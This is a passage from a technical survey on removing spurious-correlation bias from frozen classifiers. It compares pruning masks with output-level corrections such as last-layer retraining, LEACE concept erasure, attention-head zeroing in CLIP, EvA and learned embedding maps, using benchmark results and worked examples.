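Park and colleagues report no accuracy for their mask without fine-tuning, but their ablation on Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.99 separates the effect of pruning from that of reweighting. Without the contrastive loss, fine-tuning the whole network with extra weight on the suspected bias-conflicting images raised accuracy by 30.1 points, to 73.20%. Pruning the network before this fine-tuning added another 11.6 points.

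On CelebA, the PruSC mask mainly helped the weakest group. Compared with fine-tuning without the mask, it raised worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points but unbiased accuracy by only 3.3 points, from 87.2% to 90.5%.

The ablation by De Moura Matos and colleagues instead adds reweighting to pruning, and shows a gain of about four points. None of the three papers includes all four combinations of pruning and reweighting with both frozen and trainable weights. That comparison would show whether the mask does something that reweighted fine-tuning cannot, or simply gives fine-tuning a better starting point.

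### Why a mask might fail

There are three possible explanations when a mask fails. The network may never have learned the class feature. The same weights may carry both the class feature and the spurious one, so removing one also removes the other. Or the mask may have kept the right weights, but the head no longer fits the embeddings they produce.

The results at ρ = 0.999 on BiasedMNIST support the first explanation. Only about 60 of the 60,000 training images are bias-conflicting, and the original network does no better than guessing on unbiased images. *Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) trained its FFW masks on unbiased data, which should make a good subnetwork easier to find. Even so, accuracy reached only 19.9% when masking filters and 22.3% when masking weights, compared with nearly 98% at ρ = 0.99. De Moura Matos and colleagues conclude that a good subnetwork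 may not exist at ρ = 0.999. Fine-tuning after the BISE mask did reach 60.5%, but fine-tuning can teach the network something it had not learned before.

Nahon and colleagues found further support by masking copies of the network saved at different points in training at ρ = 0.99. The network fitted colour perfectly during the first pass over the data, and no mask could recover the digits at that stage. After ten passes, the network scored 16.7% on unbiased images and the masked version 46.4%, with a large standard deviation of 18.7 points. Masks worked better on copies saved later, as expected if ordinary training picks up colour first and shape afterwards.

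If shared weights were the main obstacle, switches on single weights should do clearly better than switches on whole filters, because they are more precise. The comparison by Nahon and colleagues shows no such advantage:

| Dataset and ρ | Standard training | Filter mask | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST, 0.99 | 88.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| BiasedMNIST, 0.995 | 74.2% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| BiasedMNIST, 0.997 | 46.0% | 92.5% | 89.4% |
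| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.98 | 29.9% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.99 | 23.9% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.995 | 20.5% | 52.0% | 51.6% |

Colour and shape therefore seem to separate well enough at the level of filters, at least on these two datasets. Nahon and colleagues doubt that masking only the numbers in the final embedding would work, since colour may be spread across all of them, so they put switches throughout the encoder.

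Sharing could still matter on Multi-Color MNIST. The FFW mask left all four groups there at 35% to 40% accuracy, a steep fall for digits whose left colour matches and a rise for the others. The mask may have been unable to remove the colours without losing much of the shape. But both colours fail to match the digit in only about 0.05% of the training images, so the network may instead have learned little about shape.

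When Nahon and colleagues raised the weight of the colour penalty on BiasedMNIST from 10 to 200, accuracy in predicting colour fell from 15.7% to 10.6%, close to chance, but digit accuracy also fell, from 97.8% to 23.3%. The simpler explanation for the drop in digit accuracy is that a penalty this large leaves the digit loss with little influence on training. The drop could also be evidence of sharing, if removing the last traces of colour destroyed the digit information.

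The third explanation, a poorly fitting head, has some experimental support. Batch normalisation layers subtract a stored mean from each filter's output and divide by a stored standard deviation. Both numbers come from the original network, so they no longer match the outputs once a mask has removed filters in earlier layers. De Moura Matos and colleagues repeated BISE on BiasedMNIST while updating these stored numbers:

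| ρ | Mask only | Mask with updated statistics | Mask and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| 0.995 | 92.2% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| 0.997 | 90.8% | 94.0% | 95.9% |

Updating the normalisation statistics gains 60% to 66% as much as fine-tuning, so much of fine-tuning's benefit here may come from rescaling signals rather than learning to recognise digits. When De Moura Matos and colleagues also trained the scale and shift that follow the normalisation, the results were no better. They made the updates during mask training, so the masks may have changed as well. Applying the updates to a finished mask would be a cleaner test.

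This explanation also fits PruSC's errors on CelebA, where it misclassified blond people of both sexes. Its random masks may also have caused these errors. If many keep probabilities were still near one half when mask training ended, the final on/off mask could behave differently from the random masks used in training.

A fourth explanation, needed for the Corrupted CIFAR-10 results, is that the search chose the wrong weights. At ρ = 0.99, BISE removed 92% of the parameters and gained nothing. FFW masks removed only a few per cent of a similarly trained network and reached 58%, well above the roughly 42% that both BISE and the method of Park and colleagues achieved with fine-tuning. The weights were good enough for a much better result, but the search apparently lacked the data to find it.

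### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could distinguish the four explanations for a single frozen network and a mask that failed on it. It requires balanced images, one set for fitting and another for testing:

1. Fit a new head to the original encoder.
2. Fit a new head to the masked encoder.
3. Train another mask on balanced images, keeping the existing head.

| Explanation | New head, original encoder | New head, masked encoder | Another mask, existing head |
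|---|---|---|---|
| Class feature never learned | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Same weights carry both features | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Search chose the wrong weights | Works | Fails | Works |
| Head no longer fits | Works | Works | Either |

To count as working, the new head on the trained encoder should clearly outperform a new head on the same encoder at its initial weights, because even an untrained encoder can preserve enough of a handwritten digit for a linear head to recognise it. The normalisation statistics should also be updated for the original mask first, since this takes little compute and could resolve the problem by itself.

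Published results cover some of these tests. For PruSC on CelebA, a new head fitted to the original encoder reached 79.5% worst-group accuracy on the same balanced subset, so the network had clearly learned about hair colour. There is no published result for the second test, which would show whether PruSC's mask preserved that information. For BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.999, the third test failed, but without the first test it is unclear whether the network learned anything about shape.

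### Was the unbiased subnetwork already there?

De Moura Matos and colleagues describe their subnetworks as ones that "already exist within conventionally trained models". This is true of any mask-only result in the sense that every remaining weight keeps its old value. It does not by itself show that biased training built an unbiased classifier inside the biased one and that the mask merely uncovered it.

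The main objection to this reading is that masking can give even a network with random, untrained weights high accuracy, as Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020. Such a network has not learned the task, so the mask creates the function by selecting useful combinations of weights from a very large supply. A mask over a biased network could do the same, and its success would then be weak evidence about what the network had learned.

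Filter masks provide some evidence that the method doesn't depend on memorising training images. The BiasedMNIST mask has only 240 switches, so it can store at most 240 bits. At ρ = 0.99, about 600 training images are bias-conflicting. Given the colour of such an image, nine digits are possible, so listing the correct digits for all 600 would take about 1,900 bits. The mask therefore can't have memorised these images by itself. Filter masks also do about as well as weight masks in the experiments of Nahon and colleagues, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the much larger number of switches in a weight mask.

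This reply has limits. At ρ = 0.999, memorising the labels of the 60 bias-conflicting images takes only about 190 bits, fewer than the mask has. At ρ = 0.99 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the roughly 440 bias-conflicting images take about 1,400 bits, while the ResNet-18 mask has 3,840 switches. The mask for BERT has 46,848. The more basic problem is that even a mask too small to memorise the labels could still construct a solution that the network had not learned. In the random-weight experiment described earlier, masks over hidden units alone reached 91.9% on MNIST, and a wide random layer has many units that such a mask can keep or remove.

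The failure at ρ = 0.999 is better evidence that training matters. Nahon and colleagues used the same architecture, the same kinds of mask and unbiased data at every value of ρ. If masking could turn almost any weights in this network into a digit classifier, it should have worked at ρ = 0.999 too. Masking also failed on weights from the first pass of training, which supports the same conclusion.

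Neither result quite tests random weights, though, because in both cases the network had already fitted colour. This could make its weights a worse starting point for a mask than random ones. The head had also learned to use colour. And the colour penalty might overwhelm the task loss in a network that represents little besides colour, since Nahon and colleagues had chosen the penalty's strength for a fully trained network.

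The missing control is to train the same kind of mask on an untrained network with the same architecture. Both masks should be trained with the same images, sample weights, number of switches and penalty. Both networks should also get a head fitted in the same way, since a random head would put the untrained one at a disadvantage. If the masked untrained network then performed nearly as well as the masked trained one, the mask would be creating most of the function, whereas performance near chance would mean that biased training had supplied it. The papers that introduce BISE, PruSC and the pruning method of Park and colleagues do not report this comparison. The closest substitute is the early-training experiment of Nahon and colleagues.

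For a pretrained network, the control should start from the pretrained weights, not random ones, because the features that separate cats from trucks may come from ImageNet and survive the biased training. The Corrupted CIFAR-10 results give some reason to suspect this. As ρ falls from 0.995 to 0.95, the accuracy of the uncorrected network rises from 20.5% to 43.0%, but with a filter mask it rises only from 52.0% to 61.0%. The masked network seems to rely on something that depends only weakly on how biased the later training was. If so, a mask could be a practical correction for a pretrained encoder even if the encoder learned little about the class from the biased training.

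## Correcting the output of a frozen encoder

Training a mask's switches requires running the network over the training images repeatedly. Several simpler corrections leave the encoder's internals unchanged. They compute each image's embedding once, store it, and then change the embedding or the head that takes it as input.

### A new head on balanced data

The best-known correction of this kind is Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed. It starts from a network with standard training and works as follows:

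1. Discard the head and compute embeddings for a held-out set of images with known class and attribute.
2. Keep every image of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these embeddings, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with new random draws and average the weights.

Each cell below gives worst-group and then average accuracy:

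| Dataset | Original head | New head | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

GroupDRO trains the whole network and requires an attribute label for every training sample. The new head requires attribute labels only for the validation set and comes within three points of GroupDRO in every comparison.

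Kirichenko and colleagues explain this by claiming that standard training already learns the class feature, but the old head gives it too little weight. To test the claim on Waterbirds, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained at ρ = 0.95 had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. At ρ = 1, where the training set contains no bias-conflicting birds, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

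These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned bird features before the biased training began. A second experiment avoids this problem by using small networks without pretraining. Each image had an easy digit (0 or 1) in its top half as the spurious attribute and a harder picture in its bottom half as the class. At ρ = 1 the networks' predictions ignored the bottom half, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head fitted to balanced embeddings still recovered the class with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but it failed when the bottom half showed a car or a truck. At ρ = 0.99 and 0.95 it succeeded with all three kinds of picture. The masks that did no better than chance in *Agree to Disagree* were also applied to images with two such halves, so their failure does not necessarily mean that the network lacked the information.

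If the old head is the problem, special training methods should not produce much better embeddings. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by taking encoders trained with several methods and fitting new heads to them on balanced data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with the original heads was 68.8% for standard training and 90.6% for GroupDRO. With new heads, it was 91.1% and 90%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no special method beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had new heads. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that a GroupDRO encoder is no better than an ordinary one when the new head is trained on biased data. Izmailov and colleagues found that architecture and pretraining mattered far more than the training method. A larger pretrained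 network, ConvNeXt, reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA with standard training and a new head.

Correcting predictions often doesn't require changing the geometry. For the misaligned embedding (y, 10b), a head that ignores the second number is enough. S_b and S_y stay the same, so anyone who uses the embeddings to search for similar images, or who later trains another head on biased data, still has the original problem.

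The method also has limits as a way of improving predictions. It needs images from every group, and ISIC has no malignant lesions with coloured patches. It also needs a class feature that a linear head can use, which is not guaranteed, as the car and truck pictures show. Even if the encoder has partly learned a feature, it can be hard to make predictions rely on it. For example, ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture. On images whose shape and texture disagree, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by fitting a new head to images with scrambled textures, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. When the whole network was trained on such images, it followed shape 81.4% of the time.

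*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examines individual units in the last layer of a skin-lesion classifier, where some respond to the lesion, some to the coloured patch and some to both. The retrained head drops many units, but the patch still appears to influence it in some images. A linear head can still work well with mixed units. For example, if one unit carries lesion plus patch and another carries only the patch, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. A linear head cannot fully correct the problem when no combination of units cancels the patch while keeping the lesion.

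### Deleting the attribute's direction

A new head has to learn to ignore the attribute. The alternative is to remove the attribute from the embedding, so that no linear head can use it. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for this that needs no training loop. It rests on an equivalence: no linear classifier can predict b better than a constant guess exactly when the average embedding is the same for every value of b, or in other words when every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with b. Among all linear edits that achieve this, including those that add a constant, LEACE changes the embeddings least in mean square:

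$$r(z)=z-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the embeddings, and P projects onto the direction of Σ^(−1/2)k, where k is the covariance of z with b. The formula rescales the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance, isolates the direction that correlates with b, undoes the scaling and subtracts the result. For an attribute with two values it simplifies to

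$$r(z)=z-k\,\frac{k^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{k^\top\Sigma^{-1}k}$$

The numerator of the fraction is the best linear estimate of b from the embedding, measured from its average.

This works well if the attribute and the class are unrelated in the data used to compute k and Σ. If they are correlated, the formula also deletes part of the class. Take the embedding (y + n, b), with y and b equal to −1 or 1 and n a noise term with standard deviation 0.1. The first number alone identifies the class almost perfectly. Suppose ρ = 0.99, which makes the correlation c between y and b equal to 2ρ − 1 = 0.98. Then k = (c, 1). The second number is b itself, so the linear estimate of b is exact and the denominator is 1. The erased embedding is

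$$r(z)=(y+n,\;b)-b\,(c,\;1)=(y-cb+n,\;0)$$

For a bias-aligned sample, b = y and the first number is 0.02y + n. The noise is five times as large as the remaining signal, and it pushes about 42% of these samples to the wrong side of zero. For a bias-conflicting sample, b = −y and the first number is 1.98y + n, which is never in doubt. With balanced data, c is 0 and the same formula deletes only the second number:

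| Embedding | Aligned samples correct | Conflicting samples correct | S_b | S_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure fitted at ρ = 0.99 | 58% | 100% | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Erasure fitted on balanced data | 100% | 100% | −1 | 1 |

The accuracies are for a head that uses the sign of the first number, and the similarities are for unbiased data. Erasure fitted on biased data removes the part of the class that the attribute can predict, which at ρ = 0.99 is nearly all of it. Erasure is guaranteed to hide the attribute only on data with the same correlation as the fitting data, so on an unbiased test set, guessing b as the opposite of the sign of the remaining number is still right 71% of the time.

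He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the class and the attribute are associated. The core of the argument takes two lines. Suppose an edit has removed the attribute within each class, so that the average embedding of class y is m_y whatever the value of b. The averages for the two attribute values then differ by

$$\mathbb{E}[z\mid b=1]-\mathbb{E}[z\mid b=-1]=\beta\,(m_{1}-m_{-1}),\qquad \beta=P(y=1\mid b=1)-P(y=1\mid b=-1)$$

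Erasing b over the whole population requires the left side to be 0. If β isn't 0, the two class averages must then be equal, so the class loses its linear signal too. An erasure over the whole population that keeps some of the class's linear signal therefore leaves the attribute readable within classes. In the worked example, among samples with y = 1, the remaining number is about 0.02 when b = 1 and about 1.98 when b = −1.

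He and colleagues propose to erase only the differences within each class. In the example, these lie entirely in the second number, so the first is unchanged even if the fitting data are heavily biased. The method requires a sample with known class and attribute that includes all four combinations. They address privacy, since hospitals share embeddings that may reveal more than the diagnosis, but the trade-off is the same. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The within-class version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, while the tube remained about as hard to detect as after ordinary LEACE. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, its advantage was concentrated in strongly associated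 pairs, as expected from the formula.

Linear erasure shares a weakness with W-IBMI, because both account only for group averages. Suppose one coordinate has mean 0 for both colours but a standard deviation of 1 for red digits and 3 for green ones. LEACE doesn't change this coordinate, yet guessing green whenever its value is more than 1.57 from zero, and red otherwise, gives the right colour 74% of the time. A linear head can't apply this rule, so erasure just before the head protects against it. Erasure in an earlier layer offers less protection, because the later layers are non-linear. The LEACE paper therefore applies the formula to every layer in turn when it edits a whole language model.

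### Switching off attention heads and units

Erasure needs the attribute label of many images. With CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, text can take over some of this work. Users often classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions of the classes, without fitting a head at all. In the versions of CLIP built as transformers, the image embedding is largely a sum of contributions from many attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the image. (They have nothing to do with the classification head.)

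*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) uses this sum to find out what each attention head does. Its TextSpan algorithm looks for phrases whose text embeddings best describe a head's contributions, and some heads specialise in one property. For Waterbirds, the paper reduces spurious cues by setting the direct contributions of such heads to zero, and reports the resulting accuracy by bird and background for three sizes of CLIP. The edit affects only what a head adds directly to the final embedding. Later layers still receive the head's output, so background information can reach the embedding through them.

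Deleting a head can repair the geometry if separate heads encode the class y and the spurious feature b. For example, if one head contributes (y, 0) and another contributes (0, 10b), deleting the second turns a misaligned embedding into a perfectly aligned one. But if a single head contributes (y, 10b), deleting it also removes the class information.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) edits the same kind of sum by replacing the contributions that carry the background with their average over many images. This removes their variation but keeps their constant part. Keeping it matters because CLIP compares image embeddings with fixed text embeddings, and a shift common to all images can change which description is closest. The paper also strengthens the contributions that carry the class, which switching heads off cannot do.

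He, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations*, work on ordinary image classifiers and call their method EvA. For each class, it decides which units of the final embedding are spurious, sets their weights in the classification head to zero and fits the remaining weights again. Given some unbiased data, EvA compares the distribution of a unit's values for class k in the biased and unbiased images, and it erases the units whose distributions differ most. Without unbiased data, it uses a quantity called evidence energy. Leaving out a constant factor, for unit i and class k this is the average over the training images of class k of

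$$-\,p_k\,w_{ki}\,z_i$$

where p_k is the predicted probability of the class, w_ki is the head's weight and z_i is the unit's value. A unit with value 2 and weight 1.5 scores −2.7 in an image that the network classifies with probability 0.9. With a weight of 0.1 it scores −0.18. EvA erases the units with the lowest scores, which are the ones that contribute most to confident predictions.

That is a bet on simplicity bias, since in a network that relied mainly on the class feature, the same rule would erase the class feature first. On one class of an action-recognition dataset, the two criteria agreed moderately well, with a correlation of 0.70. The results on Waterbirds, with a ResNet-18, suggest that the bet often pays off:

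| Method | Data used to fit the head | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Biased training set | 94.10% | 63.74% |
| EvA with evidence energy | Biased training set | 96.95% | 81.31% |
| DFR | Balanced validation images | 91.70% | 83.32% |
| EvA with unbiased data | Balanced validation images | 92.48% | 86.70% |

Erasing weights before refitting gains 3.4 points over DFR with the same kind of data. The second row is more striking because its head was trained on the biased training set. Worst-group accuracy there rose gradually as EvA erased more weights, then fell steeply once it had erased more than half of them. EvA used balanced validation data to choose how much to erase, but the balance seems to matter little. In a separate test with a ResNet-50, its worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.8% when the tuning data were biased instead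 of balanced, while that of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

EvA can also work with very little balanced data. He, Xu and Yao trained on 2,048 images of coloured 0s and 1s in which colour always matched the digit. With 16 balanced images, the two versions of EvA scored 92.9% and 91.6% on digits with mixed colours, compared with 57.1% for direct training. With 1,024 balanced images, direct training reached 97.2%, so EvA's advantage had mostly disappeared.

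EvA sets weights in the classification head to zero and leaves the embeddings unchanged. This is what allows it to erase a unit for one class and keep it for another. EvA therefore belongs with the methods that fit a new classification head, which also leave the geometry of the embeddings as it was. Zeroing an attention head in CLIP, however, changes the embeddings.

### Learned transformations of the embedding

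A small trainable map placed after the frozen encoder can also correct the embeddings. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a map that rescales each unit separately and needs no attribute labels. They first compute the average embedding of each class in the biased data. A training image counts as bias-conflicting if its embedding is closer to another class's average than to its own. For each class, the midpoint between the average of the bias-conflicting images and the average of the rest serves as an estimate of the class's centre in unbiased data. They then train the map to move each image's embedding towards the estimated centre of its class, and train a new classifier on the transformed embeddings. They report an average gain of about 20 points in worst-group accuracy over standard training.

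Their theory states when the labelling step works. With embeddings of the form (Bb, y), plus noise in other directions, the two groups separate exactly if

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1$$

At ρ = 0.99, the method works only if B exceeds 1.01. This is almost the same condition that defines misalignment, since S_b is greater than S_y on unbiased data when B exceeds 1. Like the clusters in PruSC, the method's groups can be detected because the encoder sorts images by the wrong attribute. However, rescaling single units can't separate a class from an attribute encoded in the same units.

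Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, allow the map to mix units. Their main test is UrbanCars, in which the classes are urban and country cars and there are two spurious attributes, the background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They began by measuring cosine similarity in frozen CLIP embeddings:

| Pair of images | Average cosine similarity |
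|---|---|
| Same class, same background | 0.630 |
| Same class, different background | 0.589 |
| Different class, same background | 0.584 |

Changing the background lowers the similarity by 0.041, and changing the class lowers it by 0.046. By these figures, CLIP is more sensitive to class than to background, as it should be, but only slightly. The second row corresponds to S_y and the third to S_b.

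The embeddings may in fact be misaligned. The averages match those of the training pairs, and in the training set the object is also correlated with the class. Only about a tenth of the pairs that differ in class but share a background also share an object, compared with about nine tenths of the pairs that share a class but differ in background. The drop of 0.046 therefore usually reflects a change of object as well as class. If the effects are additive and changing the object alone causes a drop of more than about 0.006, then the class matters less than the background and the embeddings are misaligned.

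The imbalance is much clearer among the closest pairs. Of the 16 million cross-class training pairs, 18.1% share at least one spurious attribute, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs. Since a cross-class pair that shares a spurious attribute normally contains one bias-conflicting image, Mertia and colleagues can use the closest pairs to find these images without attribute labels.

The correction is a square matrix M with about 590,000 entries, which starts as the identity. Write s_ij for the cosine similarity of images i and j after the map, 𝒫 for the selected cross-class pairs and 𝒬 for a similar number of same-class pairs that lie unusually far apart. M minimises

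$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}})+\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max(0,\,m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij})$$

The first term separates pairs until their similarity falls to m_push, and the second draws pairs together until it rises to m_pull. A linear head then learns from the transformed embeddings of the biased training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on images in which both spurious attributes are misleading:

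| Correction before the linear head | Attributes guessed by a language model | True attributes supplied |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.23% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.29% | 20.97% |
| RoboShot | 8.06% | – |
| None | 38.71% (no attributes needed) | – |
| Learned map M | 81.18% (no attributes needed) | – |

Three earlier methods, PRISM, PRISM-mini and RoboShot, use a language model to list attributes that might be spurious, convert the list into text embeddings, and remove the matching directions from the image embeddings. On UrbanCars, all three perform worse than the uncorrected embeddings. A language model can predict that country cars appear on country roads, but it has no basis for predicting the second spurious attribute, which correlates with car type only because of how researchers assembled the images.

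Naming the true attributes helped but did not close the gap. Mertia and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to overlap, because the text directions for background and object have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other. Overlap cannot fully explain the gap for PRISM-mini, which projects away all the directions it receives. Removing the whole plane spanned by two directions removes both, however much they overlap. More likely, the text directions do not match the directions along which the images vary, or the plane also contains class information, which the projection then removes, as in the LEACE example.

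Earlier methods do help in some settings, though. With one spurious attribute, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy on Biased FFHQ at ρ = 0.995 from 78.0% to 83.2%, close to the learned map's 84.0%. On Waterbirds, it lowered accuracy from 73.67% to 64.79%, while the learned map raised it to 80.01%. On UrbanCars, FairerCLIP, for which the user names the attribute, reached 58.06% when it classified by text descriptions instead of a linear head.

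A linear map can help a linear head by changing which head the biased training data produce. If v is the head's weight vector, its score for a transformed embedding is vᵀMz, which equals the score that the weight vector Mᵀv would give the original embedding. The map therefore makes no new predictions possible, apart from the effects of scaling embeddings to length 1. But logistic regression with limited weights favours directions in which the embeddings vary a lot, so stretching the class direction and shrinking the attribute direction leads it to a better solution. This is perhaps the best evidence that geometry matters in practice even when a good head already exists. A comparison with a new head fitted to balanced images on the same CLIP embeddings would be useful, but Mertia and colleagues do not report one.

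Their map moves bias-conflicting training images closer to their own class. The average one sits 47% of the way to the other class in the original embeddings and 11% of the way after the map. Mertia and colleagues note that their similarity measurements after the map describe training images and are not evidence of generalisation. The benefit also depends on the encoder. In single runs, worst-group accuracy rose by 45 points with CLIP, 24 with SigLIP, another image–text model, and only 3 with DINOv3, an image-only encoder that already scored 80.65% without correction.

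### Compared with masks

The corrections differ from masks, and from one another, mainly in the information they need and in whether they move the embeddings:

| Correction | Data for fitting | Attribute information | Do the embeddings change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head (DFR) | Small balanced set | Label for each image in that set | No |
| EvA | Biased training set or small balanced set | None, or a balanced set | No |
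| LEACE | Balanced set | Label for each image | Yes, along one direction |
| Within-class LEACE | Biased set with all combinations | Label for each image | Yes, along a few directions |
| Zeroed attention heads | None beyond the text descriptions | Someone who recognises the relevant heads | Yes |
| Learned map M | Biased training set | None | Yes, by a linear map |
| Learned mask | Usually the biased training set or part of it | Labels for BISE, none for PruSC | Yes, from inside the encoder |

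All the methods except LEACE and zeroing attention heads need class labels. "None" in the third column applies only to fitting a method, not to choosing its settings.

A balanced set large enough to choose a mask is often large enough to fit a new head, which takes minutes and has only one setting to tune. In the CelebA experiments of Le and colleagues, a new head clearly beat the mask alone, and the mask came out ahead only after fine-tuning. The BISE mask did much better without fine-tuning, but it relied on gender labels, which could also be used to build a large balanced set for a new head.

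A mask changes what the later layers receive, so in principle it could bring back a class feature that an early layer computes and a later one discards. Edits of the output (a linear head, an erased direction or a linear map) cannot do this, because they can only rearrange what is already linearly readable in the final embedding. The images with a digit above a car or truck would be a good test of this, because at ρ = 1 a new head could not recover the vehicle from the final embedding.
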